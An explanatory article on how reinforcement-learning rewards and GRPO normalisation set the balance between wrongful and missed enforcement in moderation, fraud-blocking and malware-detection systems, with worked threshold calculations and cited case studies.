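# How reinforcement learning sets the balance between wrongful and missed enforcement in moderation, takedown and fraud blocking

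## What are the two kinds of error, and why is one number not enough to judge them?

Automated enforcement is the use of software to act against content, accounts or payments that appear to break a rule or a law. Social networks use it for content moderation, which includes removing posts and disabling accounts. Hosting sites use it to take down material that someone has reported as unlawful, and banks and online shops use it to block payments that look fraudulent. Lenders use a similar method, credit scoring, to decide which loan applicants to refuse. There is too much activity to check everything by hand. Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

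Moderation, takedown and fraud-blocking systems all make two kinds of mistake. A false positive, or wrongful enforcement, is an action against content, an account or a payment that broke no rule. A false negative, or missed violation, is a real violation or fraud that the system lets through. Some newer systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which each decision gets a numerical score and training adjusts the model to raise its scores. Whoever sets the scores also sets, knowingly or not, how many mistakes of one kind the system will make to avoid one of the other.

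### Counting the errors

In most enforcement systems, a model estimates the probability that a case is a violation, and the system acts when the estimate passes a cut-off called the decision threshold. For a given model, raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. A better model can reduce both errors at once.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them break its rules. Its system acts on 90% of the violations and 1% of the innocent posts.

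| | System acts | System does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post breaks a rule | 9,000 | 1,000 (false negatives) | 10,000 |
| Post breaks no rule | 9,900 (false positives) | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

The usual measures all come from this table and differ mainly in what they divide by. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real violations, here 1%. Recall is the share of real violations that the system acted on, here 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it acted against, here 9,900 out of 990,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct, here 9,000 out of 18,900, or 47.6%. So more than half of this system's removals are wrong, even though it has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. This happens because the base rate is low. There are 99 innocent posts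 for every violation, so 1% of the innocent posts (9,900) is more than 90% of the violations (9,000).

Real base rates are often lower than 1%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. Prevalence falls when enforcement improves, so it probably understates the share of uploads that break the rules. With a base rate of 0.1%, the system in the example would act correctly on 900 posts and wrongly on 9,990. Its precision would drop to about 8%, even with the same model and threshold. Payment fraud is rarer still. European regulators found that it made up about 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024, or one euro in 50,000, according to The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses*.

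The same errors can look large or negligible depending on the denominator. In the worked example, wrongful removals are just under 1% of all posts but 52% of removals. Meta reports that it removed less than 0.1% of all content by mistake, and also that false positives more than doubled in the fourth quarter of 2025.

### Who suffers each error

A wrongful removal harms the author of the post, who loses an audience and perhaps an account. A wrongly blocked payment harms the buyer and the seller, who loses the sale, and a wrongly refused loan harms the applicant. Missed violations instead harm the target of the abuse, the victim of the fraud, and the bank or seller that has to cover the loss.

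Whether the bank or the customer pays for a missed fraud depends on the payment method. In Europe, losses from fraudulent credit transfers came to €2.2 billion in 2024, and the European Central Bank found that customers bore about 85% of them. A bank that counted only its own losses on transfers would leave out most of the harm.

Adding the two errors together hides all of this. Suppose the platform in the example raises its threshold, so that recall falls to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. False positives drop from 9,900 to 990, while missed violations rise from 1,000 to 4,000. The total number of mistakes falls by more than half, from 10,900 to 4,990, and precision rises to 86%. Authors are much better off, but targets of abuse face four times as many violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is, which the total does not measure.

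Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, has the same defect. The original system in the example has an accuracy of 98.9%, while a system that never removed anything would score 99.0%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking systems by accuracy is mathematically the same as ranking them by total harm if both errors are assumed to be equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, they point out, that would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

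### The cost matrix

The standard remedy is to write down what each outcome is worth. A cost matrix is a two-by-two table with one entry for each combination of what the system did and what was true. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives an example for a bank deciding on a card payment of x dollars, with gains as positive numbers and losses as negative ones:

| | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is legitimate |
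|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +$20 | −$20 |
| Approve | −x | +0.02x |

In this example the bank is liable for fraud, so it loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent payment. It earns 2% when it approves an honest one. Refusing a fraudulent payment has some value because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. Refusing an honest buyer costs the bank $20 because, in Elkan's words, "it annoys a customer".

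The bank can use the table to turn a probability of fraud into a decision. If a $1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, approving it has an expected value of 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $1,000, a loss of $82. Refusing it has an expected value of 0.1 × $20 − 0.9 × $20, a loss of $16. The bank should therefore refuse, even though the payment is 90% likely to be legitimate. For a $50 payment with the same risk, approval loses about $4 on average and refusal still loses $16, so the bank should approve. Elkan also shows that, for any sensible table, the decision depends only on whether the probability of fraud exceeds a single threshold, which is set by the table's four entries.

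Filling in the table is harder than using it because few of the harms beyond the stolen amount have a market price. Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* lists further misuse of the card and damage to the company's reputation as additional consequences of a missed fraud. For a wrongful block, it lists inconvenience, wasted investigation and reputational damage.

Elkan also warns against inconsistent accounting in cost matrices. A well-known set of German credit data came with a matrix that assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same entry. The cost of 1 is a forgone profit and should instead be recorded as a gain on the loan that is repaid. This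 correction leaves the individual decisions the same but changes the totals. Suppose one bank has one customer for each of the four outcomes in the matrix, and another has four borrowers who all repay. The second bank is 8 units ahead under consistent accounting, but only 6 ahead under the flawed matrix.

A larger omission in both tables is that they include only the bank's losses. The $20 is what the bank loses when a refusal annoys a customer. Neither table includes the harm to the customer, who may be stranded at a petrol station.

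### How reinforcement learning works

Sutton and Barto, in the field's standard textbook, define reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward. A model faces a situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. It then changes its own settings so that actions with high rewards become more likely. (Papers in the field call the resulting rule of behaviour a "policy", a word that platforms use for their content rules; here "trained model" stands for the one and "rules" for the other.)

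In the simplest setting each case stands alone: a post arrives, the model removes it or leaves it up, a reward follows, and the next post arrives. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the training of language models on single replies in this setting and gives the prototype of the update rule, a method from 1992 called REINFORCE:

change in the model's parameters ∝ R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

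Here x is the case, y is the action the model took, R is the reward, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gave that action. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. A large reward produces a large step in that direction, a reward of zero produces no step, and a negative reward produces a step in the opposite direction.

A toy version makes the role of the penalty visible. Let a model remove a given post with probability p, and let one adjustable number control p through the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. Averaged over both actions, the rule moves that number in proportion to

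p(1 − p) × (reward for removing − reward for leaving up).

If a post is innocent, and the model earns −1 for removing it and 0 for leaving it up, training makes the model less likely to remove similar posts. With a penalty of −5, the training update from the same post is five times as large. The entries of a cost matrix can serve directly as rewards in training, whereas Elkan's bank applied them after the model had produced its probabilities.

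Most classifiers use supervised learning, in which the model receives the correct label for every training example and learns to reproduce it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives a reward after acting but is never given the correct action, and its actions affect the data it will see later. The learner therefore has to try different actions. For example, a fraud system that blocks every doubtful payment will not discover which of them were honest.

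In moderation the contrast is often less sharp, because the reward comes from a human label. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model writes a text summary of a post containing images or video, and a second model judges from the summary whether the post breaks a rule. The first model earns 1 if that judgment matches the label and 0 if it does not, so the average reward is accuracy. A wrongful removal and a missed violation both earn 0, which means the reward weights the two errors equally even though it looks free of value judgments.

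### Why enforcement teams use it

Reinforcement learning is attractive partly because the reward can be anything measurable. Supervised training needs a formula that compares the model's output with a right answer, and no such formula exists for "how many people saw hate speech this week". But a platform can measure something close to that number and use the measurement as the reward.

Enforcement also involves more choices than removing something or leaving it alone. *Predictive Response Optimization*, by Wilson, Goh and colleagues, describes a system at Meta that chooses among responses such as banning a user, blocking a request, showing a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) and waiting for more evidence.

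The newest use of reinforcement learning is to train language models to read a platform's rules and reason about whether a post breaks them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier is not given the rules but infers them from thousands of examples that people have labelled, so it must be retrained when the rules change. OpenAI trained its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts, which taught it to reason from the written rules to a verdict. The company can then change the rules without retraining the model.

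Labels are also slow to produce. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report from Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that rule-writers begin by labelling a few hundred examples, and that expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week. In their three moderation tasks, models trained only by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fitted to tens of thousands of labels. OpenAI, however, found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its public version of the tool. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues trained their models for the specific task, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard has to apply whatever rules a developer gives it.

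Both companies have controls outside the reward for adjusting the balance of errors. Liu and colleagues set the decision threshold after training, on separate data, to reach a target for precision, recall or cost. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall and passes what they flag to Safety Reasoner. A false positive at the first stage then uses some computing time, and harms a user only if the second stage makes the same mistake.

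### An early case: Facebook's Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer

In the autumn of 2020 Facebook, now Meta, deployed the Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer (RIO) to improve the classifiers that checked every upload to Facebook and Instagram for hate speech. Facebook's *Training AI to detect hate speech in the real world* (2020) describes the problem RIO was meant to solve. One model predicted whether a post was hate speech, and a separate system decided whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Engineers worked only on the predictions, so a model could improve on their tests by catching posts that hardly anyone saw while missing others that spread widely. RIO was designed to use measurements from the live platform as its reward and to tune everything upstream, from the choice of training examples to the design of the model.

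At launch, Facebook described only part of this system as working, the component that selected the most useful training examples. The controller that would propose new model designs and the simulator that would score them were still to come. According to Facebook's *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020), a companion post by its chief technology officer, RIO let the company concentrate training on violations that its live models had previously missed, in an effort to reduce false negatives. Facebook acknowledges in both posts that a false positive can cut people off from friends or hamper their expression, but it gives no number in either for how much such an error weighed in the reward.

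The results are hard to attribute to RIO. The companion post reported that AI had found 94.7% of the hate speech that Facebook removed, up from 80.5% a year earlier, but RIO had gone live only at the end of the quarter measured. The figure also differs from recall because it excludes violations that nobody caught, and it does not measure wrongful removals. The following summer, Facebook credited RIO with helping to reduce hate speech significantly in the first half of 2021, according to TechBriefly's *Facebook showcases AI advances in content moderation* (2021), but RIO was one of several changes made at about the same time.

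An outside critic objected at the time, in Interconnects' *Facebook Case Study*, that Facebook had not properly explained what its live tests measured. A diagram in the announcement referred to advertisement clicks and user responses, which seemed an odd basis for judging hate speech. The critic worried that reinforcement learning might change the definition of hate speech instead of detecting it. The worry was speculative, but nobody outside the company could test it because Facebook had not disclosed the reward.

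## How does a reward turn into a decision to act?

The rewards used to train a model indirectly determine how sure it must be before it removes a post or blocks a payment. Elkan published a short calculation of this threshold in 2001 for classifiers that output probabilities. The same calculation gives the threshold that a reinforcement-learning system will reach if its training succeeds.

### The threshold formula

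Write rTP for the reward for acting on a real violation, rFP for acting on an innocent case, rFN for missing a violation and rTN for leaving an innocent case alone. Let q be the probability that a case is a violation. The average rewards are then

- for acting: q × rTP + (1 − q) × rFP
- for doing nothing: q × rFN + (1 − q) × rTN

Acting is better when its average is the larger, which means when

q × (rTP − rFN) > (1 − q) × (rTN − rFP).

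Solving for q gives the threshold:

q > (rTN − rFP) / [(rTN − rFP) + (rTP − rFN)]

The term rTN − rFP is the total reward a model loses by acting against an innocent case, since it takes the penalty and also forgoes the reward for leaving the case alone. Similarly, rTP − rFN is the total reward it loses by missing a case it should have acted on. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, call these differences "shifted" costs and show that a classifier's total cost is a fixed minimum plus the number of errors of each kind multiplied by its shifted cost.

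The threshold for acting depends only on the reward lost through a miss divided by the reward lost through a wrongful action. This is the effective cost ratio, k, and the threshold is 1/(1 + k). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is as bad as four wrongful actions, it is 20%. If a wrongful action is as bad as nine misses, k is 1/9 and the threshold is 90%. Multiplying all four rewards by ten, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the threshold.

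The formula requires a right decision to earn more than a wrong one, both for violations and for innocent cases. Elkan points out that otherwise it is best to treat every case alike. For example, if a system earned as much for missing a violation as for catching it, and still lost reward for each wrongful action, it would do best never to act.

### How training arrives at the threshold

Reinforcement learning reaches this threshold without anyone computing it. In the toy model of the previous section, each update was proportional to the reward for removing a post minus the reward for leaving it up. Suppose the model cannot tell the posts in some group apart, and a share q of them are violations. Averaged over the group, that difference is

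q × (rTP − rFN) − (1 − q) × (rTN − rFP) = (sum of the two prices) × (q − threshold).

When the share of violations in a group is above the threshold, the difference is positive, so training makes removal more likely until the model removes nearly every post in the group. Below the threshold, the model learns to leave them all up. With a threshold of one third, a fully trained model removes every post in a group where 34% are violations, including the 66% that aren't.

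The push also shrinks as q approaches the threshold, so the model learns most slowly on borderline cases. If training stops early, it may still get some of them wrong.

### What the formula assumes

Because the formula treats each decision separately, it fails when a decision affects later ones or when a system can gather more evidence before deciding. Even one extra option changes the result. *DRMD*, an Android malware detector trained by reinforcement learning, makes a single decision about each app but can also send a risky one to a person for labelling. Suppose that either error carries a penalty of 1, a correct decision carries none, and review by a person who is always right carries a penalty of 0.1. Acting is then best when the probability of malware is above 90%, doing nothing is best when it is below 10%, and review is best in between.

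*To do or not to do* (Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues, 2021) points out that the threshold also requires calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases. Suppose the threshold is one third and a model gives each post in a group a 40% chance of breaking a rule, when only 20% of them do. The model will remove them all, although leaving them up would earn a higher reward. If the model still ranks cases correctly, Elkan's remedy is to find by experiment which score corresponds to the intended probability. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a related method that tries many thresholds on separate data and keeps the one with the lowest total cost.

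Finally, the training data must contain violations in the same proportion as live traffic, or the threshold must be corrected. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the correction. If a model was trained on r violations per innocent case and live traffic has r′ per innocent case, a threshold of 50% becomes r/(r + r′). For example, if half the training cases were violations and 1% of live posts break the rules, the corrected threshold is 99%. If the threshold stayed at 50%, the model would remove far more innocent posts than its designers intended.

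### A stated ratio of 4:1 that works as 2:1

The cost ratio depends on the reward for correct answers as well as the penalties for errors. *SA-DRL* (Ferdous, Islam and Islam, 2026) describes a detector for ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The detector's reward is +1 for a correct answer, −2 for a miss and −0.5 for a false alarm. A miss therefore scores 3 points less than a correct answer, and a false alarm scores 1.5 points less, which gives a ratio of 2:1 and a threshold of one third. The penalties alone would give a ratio of 4:1 and a threshold of one fifth.

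But each error also forfeits the +1. A false alarm costs 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and a miss costs 1 + 2 = 3. The effective ratio is 2:1, and the threshold is 1.5/4.5, or one third. Ferdous and colleagues do this division themselves and report an effective ratio of 2, though they otherwise describe the design as 4:1. With the same two penalties, the reward for correct answers alone can move the threshold a long way:

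| Reward for a correct answer | Stated ratio | Effective ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4:1 | 4:1 | 20% |
| +1 | 4:1 | 2:1 | 33% |
| +10 | 4:1 | 1.14:1 | 47% |

The larger the reward for being right, the closer the system comes to treating both errors equally. To get an effective ratio of 4:1 while keeping the +1 reward, the designers would have needed a penalty of −5 for a miss.

They chose the 4:1 ratio to point training in the right direction while avoiding large penalties that might make learning unstable. They did not derive it from measured costs or claim it was a precise cost ratio. They call it deliberately conservative, since they cite an average recovery cost of $1.53 million for ransomware, whereas a false alarm usually leads to a quarantine that an analyst can reverse.

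To test the reward, they ran 1,000 ransomware samples from 30 families and 1,000 harmless programs on an isolated Windows system and summarised each program's behaviour in 103 numbers. They then trained four reinforcement-learning algorithms with this reward and with an even one (+1 for right, −1 for wrong), in a total of 480 training runs. The programs arrive in random order and a decision doesn't affect which comes next, so the one-step formula applies.

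In a comparison where only the reward differed, the share of ransomware missed fell from 1.4% to 0.8%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.7% to 0.9%. Among the 2,000 programs, that is six fewer misses and two more false alarms. The 43% fall in misses comes from this comparison, although the abstract presents it as an average over all configurations. The average miss rate over all configurations fell from 3.01% to 2.22%, a drop of 26%.

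The increase in false alarms also varied. When the same algorithm started from a different random seed, misses fell from 1.3% to 0.8% while false alarms rose from 0.6% to 1.7%. That is five fewer misses for every eleven additional false alarms, which is roughly break-even at an effective ratio of 2:1.

Ferdous and colleagues consider the rise of 0.2 percentage points in false alarms negligible because a quarantine is reversible. That judgment depends heavily on the even mix of ransomware and harmless programs in their test. If 1% of a million programs were ransomware, the same changes in error rates would mean 60 fewer misses and 1,980 more false alarms, or 33 false alarms for each miss avoided. A company might accept that for ransomware, but the ratio is very different from 2:1. Ferdous and colleagues list the balanced data as a limitation and advise users to recalibrate the ratio.

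### Raising the price of a miss

*Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Birman, Hindi and colleagues, 2019) describes SPIREL, a system that can consult up to four malware detectors about a Windows file. The detectors' average running times range from 0.7 to 44 seconds. At each step, SPIREL either runs another detector or gives its verdict. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one brings a penalty that grows with the time spent on the file. Three further experiments tested the effect of raising the penalty for a miss to 10, 50 and 100 times the penalty for a false alarm. Half of the files were malicious.

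| Penalty for a miss, relative to a false alarm | Misses per 10,000 files | False alarms per 10,000 files | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 196 | 10.5 seconds |
| 10 | 113 | 279 | 15.4 seconds |
| 50 | 102 | 366 | 18.7 seconds |
| 100 | 89 | 547 | 25.5 seconds |

Going from 1 to 10 avoided 69 misses but added 83 false alarms. Going from 10 to 100 avoided only 24 more misses and added another 268 false alarms. By then SPIREL was catching most of what its detectors could distinguish, and each further catch meant flagging many harmless files.

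The effective ratios are again lower than the stated ones. A wrong verdict after four seconds of analysis carries a basic penalty of about 3. At a stated ratio of 10:1, a miss scores 31 less than a correct verdict (the penalty of 30 plus the forgone reward of 1) and a false alarm scores 4 less, so the effective ratio is just under 8:1.

The penalties also changed how much evidence SPIREL collected. With equal penalties, it gave a verdict on 83% of files after running one detector. With a 100:1 penalty ratio, it ran at least two detectors on every file.

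Birman and colleagues argue from these results that adjusting a threshold can be a blunt way to balance errors, because it expresses an organisation's priorities only indirectly, while a reward specifies them directly. This argument is hard to defend for a single decision based on a given probability, because each cost ratio corresponds to exactly one threshold, and a company can change the threshold without retraining the model. Elkan likewise recommends, for two standard kinds of classifier, learning the probabilities from the data as they are and then computing the best decision from them.

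The argument is stronger for a system that also chooses how much evidence to gather, since a cut-off applied at the end cannot control that choice. Birman and colleagues compared SPIREL with fixed combinations of detectors at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and report that SPIREL performed best. But a cost ratio of 10:1 calls for a threshold of about 0.09, so the comparison left out the thresholds that would have been competitive with SPIREL at its higher cost ratios.

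### A reward for a minimum precision

A platform may find it hard to price its errors but easy to require that, say, 90% of its removals be correct. Such a requirement also converts into a reward. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrongful actions, a minimum precision of *a* means that

TP / (TP + FP) ≥ *a*.

Multiplying both sides by TP + FP and collecting terms gives

(1 − *a*) × TP − *a* × FP ≥ 0.

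Each correct action adds 1 − *a* to the left side, and each wrongful one subtracts *a*. A designer can use these amounts as the rewards, with zero for doing nothing. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for payments at eBay. If the minimum, *a*, is 90%, a correct block earns 0.1 and a wrongful one loses 0.9.

In the threshold formula, rTN − rFP is now *a* and rTP − rFN is 1 − *a*. These two differences add up to 1, so the threshold is *a*.

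Researchers use the same reward to teach language models when to decline a question. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a model with a requested confidence of 85% earns 0.15 for a correct answer, loses 0.85 for a wrong one and gets zero for "I don't know". *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) divides these rewards by 1 − *a*, where *a* is the requested confidence. A correct answer then always earns 1, and a wrong one loses 9 when *a* is 90%, but the threshold for answering is still *a*.

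Neither version guarantees the intended behaviour. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out, the reward encourages the model to answer only when it is confident enough, but does not ensure that it accurately estimates its chance of being right. The other paper reports that the error rates of earlier models barely changed when the requested confidence changed. An enforcement model with the same weakness could keep blocking payments that had a 70% chance of being fraudulent, even if its reward were designed to require a 90% chance.

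When the model does learn the threshold, it applies the minimum to the least certain case it acts on, so its average precision is higher than the minimum. For example, if there are three groups of 100 payments, with fraud probabilities of 99%, 92% and 80%, and the minimum is 90%, the model blocks only the first two groups. It gets 191 of 200 blocks right, a precision of 95.5%. Blocking all three groups would have given 271 correct blocks out of 300, or 90.3%, which still meets the requirement. Under this reward, the model therefore lets through 80 frauds that the company's rule would have allowed it to stop, and avoids wrongly blocking 20 honest buyers.

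Whether that is a fault depends on what the company meant by its minimum of "90% precision", which could apply to the average over all blocks or to each block. If it meant the average, the company can set the threshold after training, as Liu and colleagues do at Meta, or add a bonus *b* for each correct block, which lowers the threshold to *a*/(1 + *b*). A bonus of 0.2 lowers it to 75%, so the model would also block the third group. If the company meant that it should never block a buyer on less than 90% certainty, the original reward is the right one.

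### What a fixed penalty cannot express

The same wrongful action can do very different amounts of harm to different people. Payment fraud systems can partly account for this because the amount at stake is on record. In Elkan's card example, a $50 payment is refused when the probability of fraud exceeds about 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* extends this to a separate threshold for every record. But a platform seldom knows how much a suspension would harm a particular user.

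Suppose a wrongful suspension does 1 unit of harm to each of nine users in ten, and 91 units to the tenth, who earns a living through the account. The average harm is 10. If a missed violation also does 10 units of harm, a system that applies the average as a fixed penalty for every wrongful suspension will suspend any user it considers more than 50% likely to have broken the rules. Separate penalties would put the threshold at 9% for the nine users and 90% for the tenth. The fixed penalty therefore protects the nine more than their losses justify, and the tenth far too little.

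Lombardo and colleagues simulated costs that vary from case to case and found that a measure built on average costs tracked the true total closely in almost all the scenarios they examined. This supports using averages to compare classifiers by total cost, but it does not help the tenth user, whose individual loss is not visible in the total.

Because rewards add up, enough correct decisions can offset any wrongful one, even one that does permanent harm. If a frozen account puts a shop out of business, unfreezing the account later does not repair the damage, and neither do correct decisions about other shops. Ferdous and colleagues justify their heavier penalty partly on the grounds that encryption is often irreversible while a quarantine is not, but in their reward it is only twice the lighter one.

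A bigger penalty for wrongful bans only raises the threshold for acting. If a wrongful ban counts as 1,000 misses, the system bans an account when the probability of a violation is above about 99.9%, and the number of wrongful bans can still grow with the number of cases. An infinite penalty raises the threshold to 100%, so the system bans no one whose case leaves any doubt. A platform that wants to ban some accounts permanently without trading one person's livelihood for many correct decisions needs a safeguard outside the reward, such as human approval of each permanent ban.

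## What happens to the balance when a language model is trained to enforce rules?

The rule-enforcing language models described below were all trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO rescales rewards before using them, which can cancel a difference that designers deliberately set between the penalties for wrongful and missed enforcement. The balance of errors then depends on other choices, above all the mix of training examples.

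### How GRPO works

Training on one post goes as follows.

1. The model receives the rules and the post and writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen, each with its own reasoning and verdict. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A program compares each verdict with the post's label and gives each answer a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
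4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. The outcome is the answer's "advantage".
5. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

Steps 3 and 4 together are called group normalisation. Subtracting the average removes the need for the second model that older methods train to predict the expected reward. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale.

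Suppose six of eight answers are right. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = +0.577, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75/0.433 = −1.732.

If all eight answers agree, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the post. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that one answer is right and G is the number of answers. The more consistently a model makes a mistake, the more often all its answers will be wrong together. If it wrongly removes some kind of innocent post 95% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight will be unanimously wrong, and it will learn nothing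 from them, however large the penalty.

### How unequal penalties disappear

All the answers in a group judge the same post, which has one true label. The only possible error is wrongful removal if the post is innocent, or a missed violation if it breaks a rule. A group therefore never contains both kinds of error, and if the reward depends only on the verdict, the group contains at most two different rewards.

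Dividing by the standard deviation removes the gap between them. Take the eight answers again, with six right ones that each earn 1, and compare two penalties for a wrong answer:

| Reward for a wrong answer | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 1.299 | +0.577 | −1.732 |
| −0.5 | 0.625 | 0.650 | +0.577 | −1.732 |

The larger penalty doubles both the distance of every reward from the average and the standard deviation, so the advantages, which are the first divided by the second, stay the same. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) gives the formulas for rewards of 1 and 0. If a share s of the answers is right, the advantage is √((1 − s)/s) for a right answer and −√(s/(1 − s)) for a wrong one. The same formulas hold for any two rewards, as long as the right answer earns more.

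The toy model used earlier shows the effect on the decision threshold. Again, p is the probability of removal and q is the share of violations among similar posts. According to Bay and Yearick, the size of a GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation for rewards of 1 and 0, which is about √(p(1 − p)) when there are many answers. A violation pushes the model towards removal by that amount, and an innocent post pushes it away by the same amount. The average push is

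√(p(1 − p)) × [q − (1 − q)] = √(p(1 − p)) × (2q − 1).

This is positive when q is above 50%, whatever the penalties. With GRPO, the rewards used for the ransomware detector described earlier would have produced a threshold of 50% instead of one third. The reward for 90% precision would also fail, because after normalisation the model would block any payment more likely than not to be fraudulent.

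This result is algebraic and describes the average update before the limit in step 5 applies. It relies on a property that Hou (2026) points out in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, that multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the advantages unchanged. Reversing 10% of the grades at random shrinks the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, so the property implies little damage. Hou's experiment on school mathematics supports this. In two training runs with such grades, a small model improved 91% and 106% as much as it did with correct grades. But Hou penalised all errors equally, so the experiment did not test what happens to a deliberate cost ratio.

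### When the inequality survives

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The size of each update then grows with the gap between the two rewards, so the ordinary threshold formula applies again. This change need not make the model worse, since Dr. GRPO had the highest accuracy in both runs of Hou's comparison of four variants on mathematics, though the differences were small. Another popular variant, DAPO, discards unanimous groups but keeps the division, so it does not restore the cost ratio.

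Other parts of the reward can also preserve some of the inequality between the two penalties, because they add to the standard deviation. Suppose a miss scores 3 points less than a correct answer and a wrongful removal scores 1.5 less, a ratio of 2:1. Half the answers in each group are right, and every answer also gets a style score unrelated to its verdict. If the style scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, normalisation changes the penalties to 1.90 and 1.66, a ratio of 1.14:1. If they have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 1.7:1. The penalty ratio after normalisation would then depend partly on how much the model's style varies.

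A designer can also give violations more weight than innocent posts. The designer has to multiply the advantages by this weight or repeat the violating examples, because group normalisation would cancel a weight on the whole reward. If each violation counts four times, the threshold falls to 20%.

Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuardBench*, trained models to judge whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient and to flag which of 17 risks apply. A false positive is a safe prescription that the model calls unsafe. They subtracted the average reward of each group of eight answers but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than of the group. Every case in a batch shares this divisor, so unequal penalties remain unequal after the division.

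Khosravi and colleagues chose all the weights by hand. In a first run, the model began to miss more unsafe cases and flag too many risks, so they added two penalties: 1.0 for calling an unsafe prescription safe and 0.3 for each false risk flag. They based this change on training and validation results, without using the test cases.

The ratio of the two penalties is 3.3:1, but both errors also forfeit more than 2 points for a correct answer. Under the published formula, calling a safe prescription unsafe because of one false flag scores 2.3 points less than the right answer, while calling a prescription with one real risk safe scores about 3.4 less. The effective ratio in these simple cases is about 1.5:1, compared with about 1.2:1 without the two added penalties. The revision therefore lowered the threshold for calling a prescription unsafe from about 46% to 41%, a much smaller change than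 a 3.3:1 ratio would imply.

The same reward moved different models in opposite directions. The table compares each model before and after GRPO on 379 unsafe and 350 safe prescriptions. All the models had already learned the task from worked examples.

| Model | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% | 95.5% | 24.6% | 12.9% |
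| Qwen3-8B | 97.4% | 97.4% | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 98.7% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 95.3% | 98.4% | 15.4% | 40.1% |

For ShieldGemma-2B, a model built to screen harmful content, GRPO avoided about 12 misses and added about 86 wrongful blocks. That is about seven wrongful blocks for each miss avoided, far more than a ratio of 1.5:1 would justify. The threshold formula describes where a model ends up if training succeeds, but these models trained for a single pass through the data, with a reward based mostly on naming the right risks, and the model's behavior before training evidently still affected the result.

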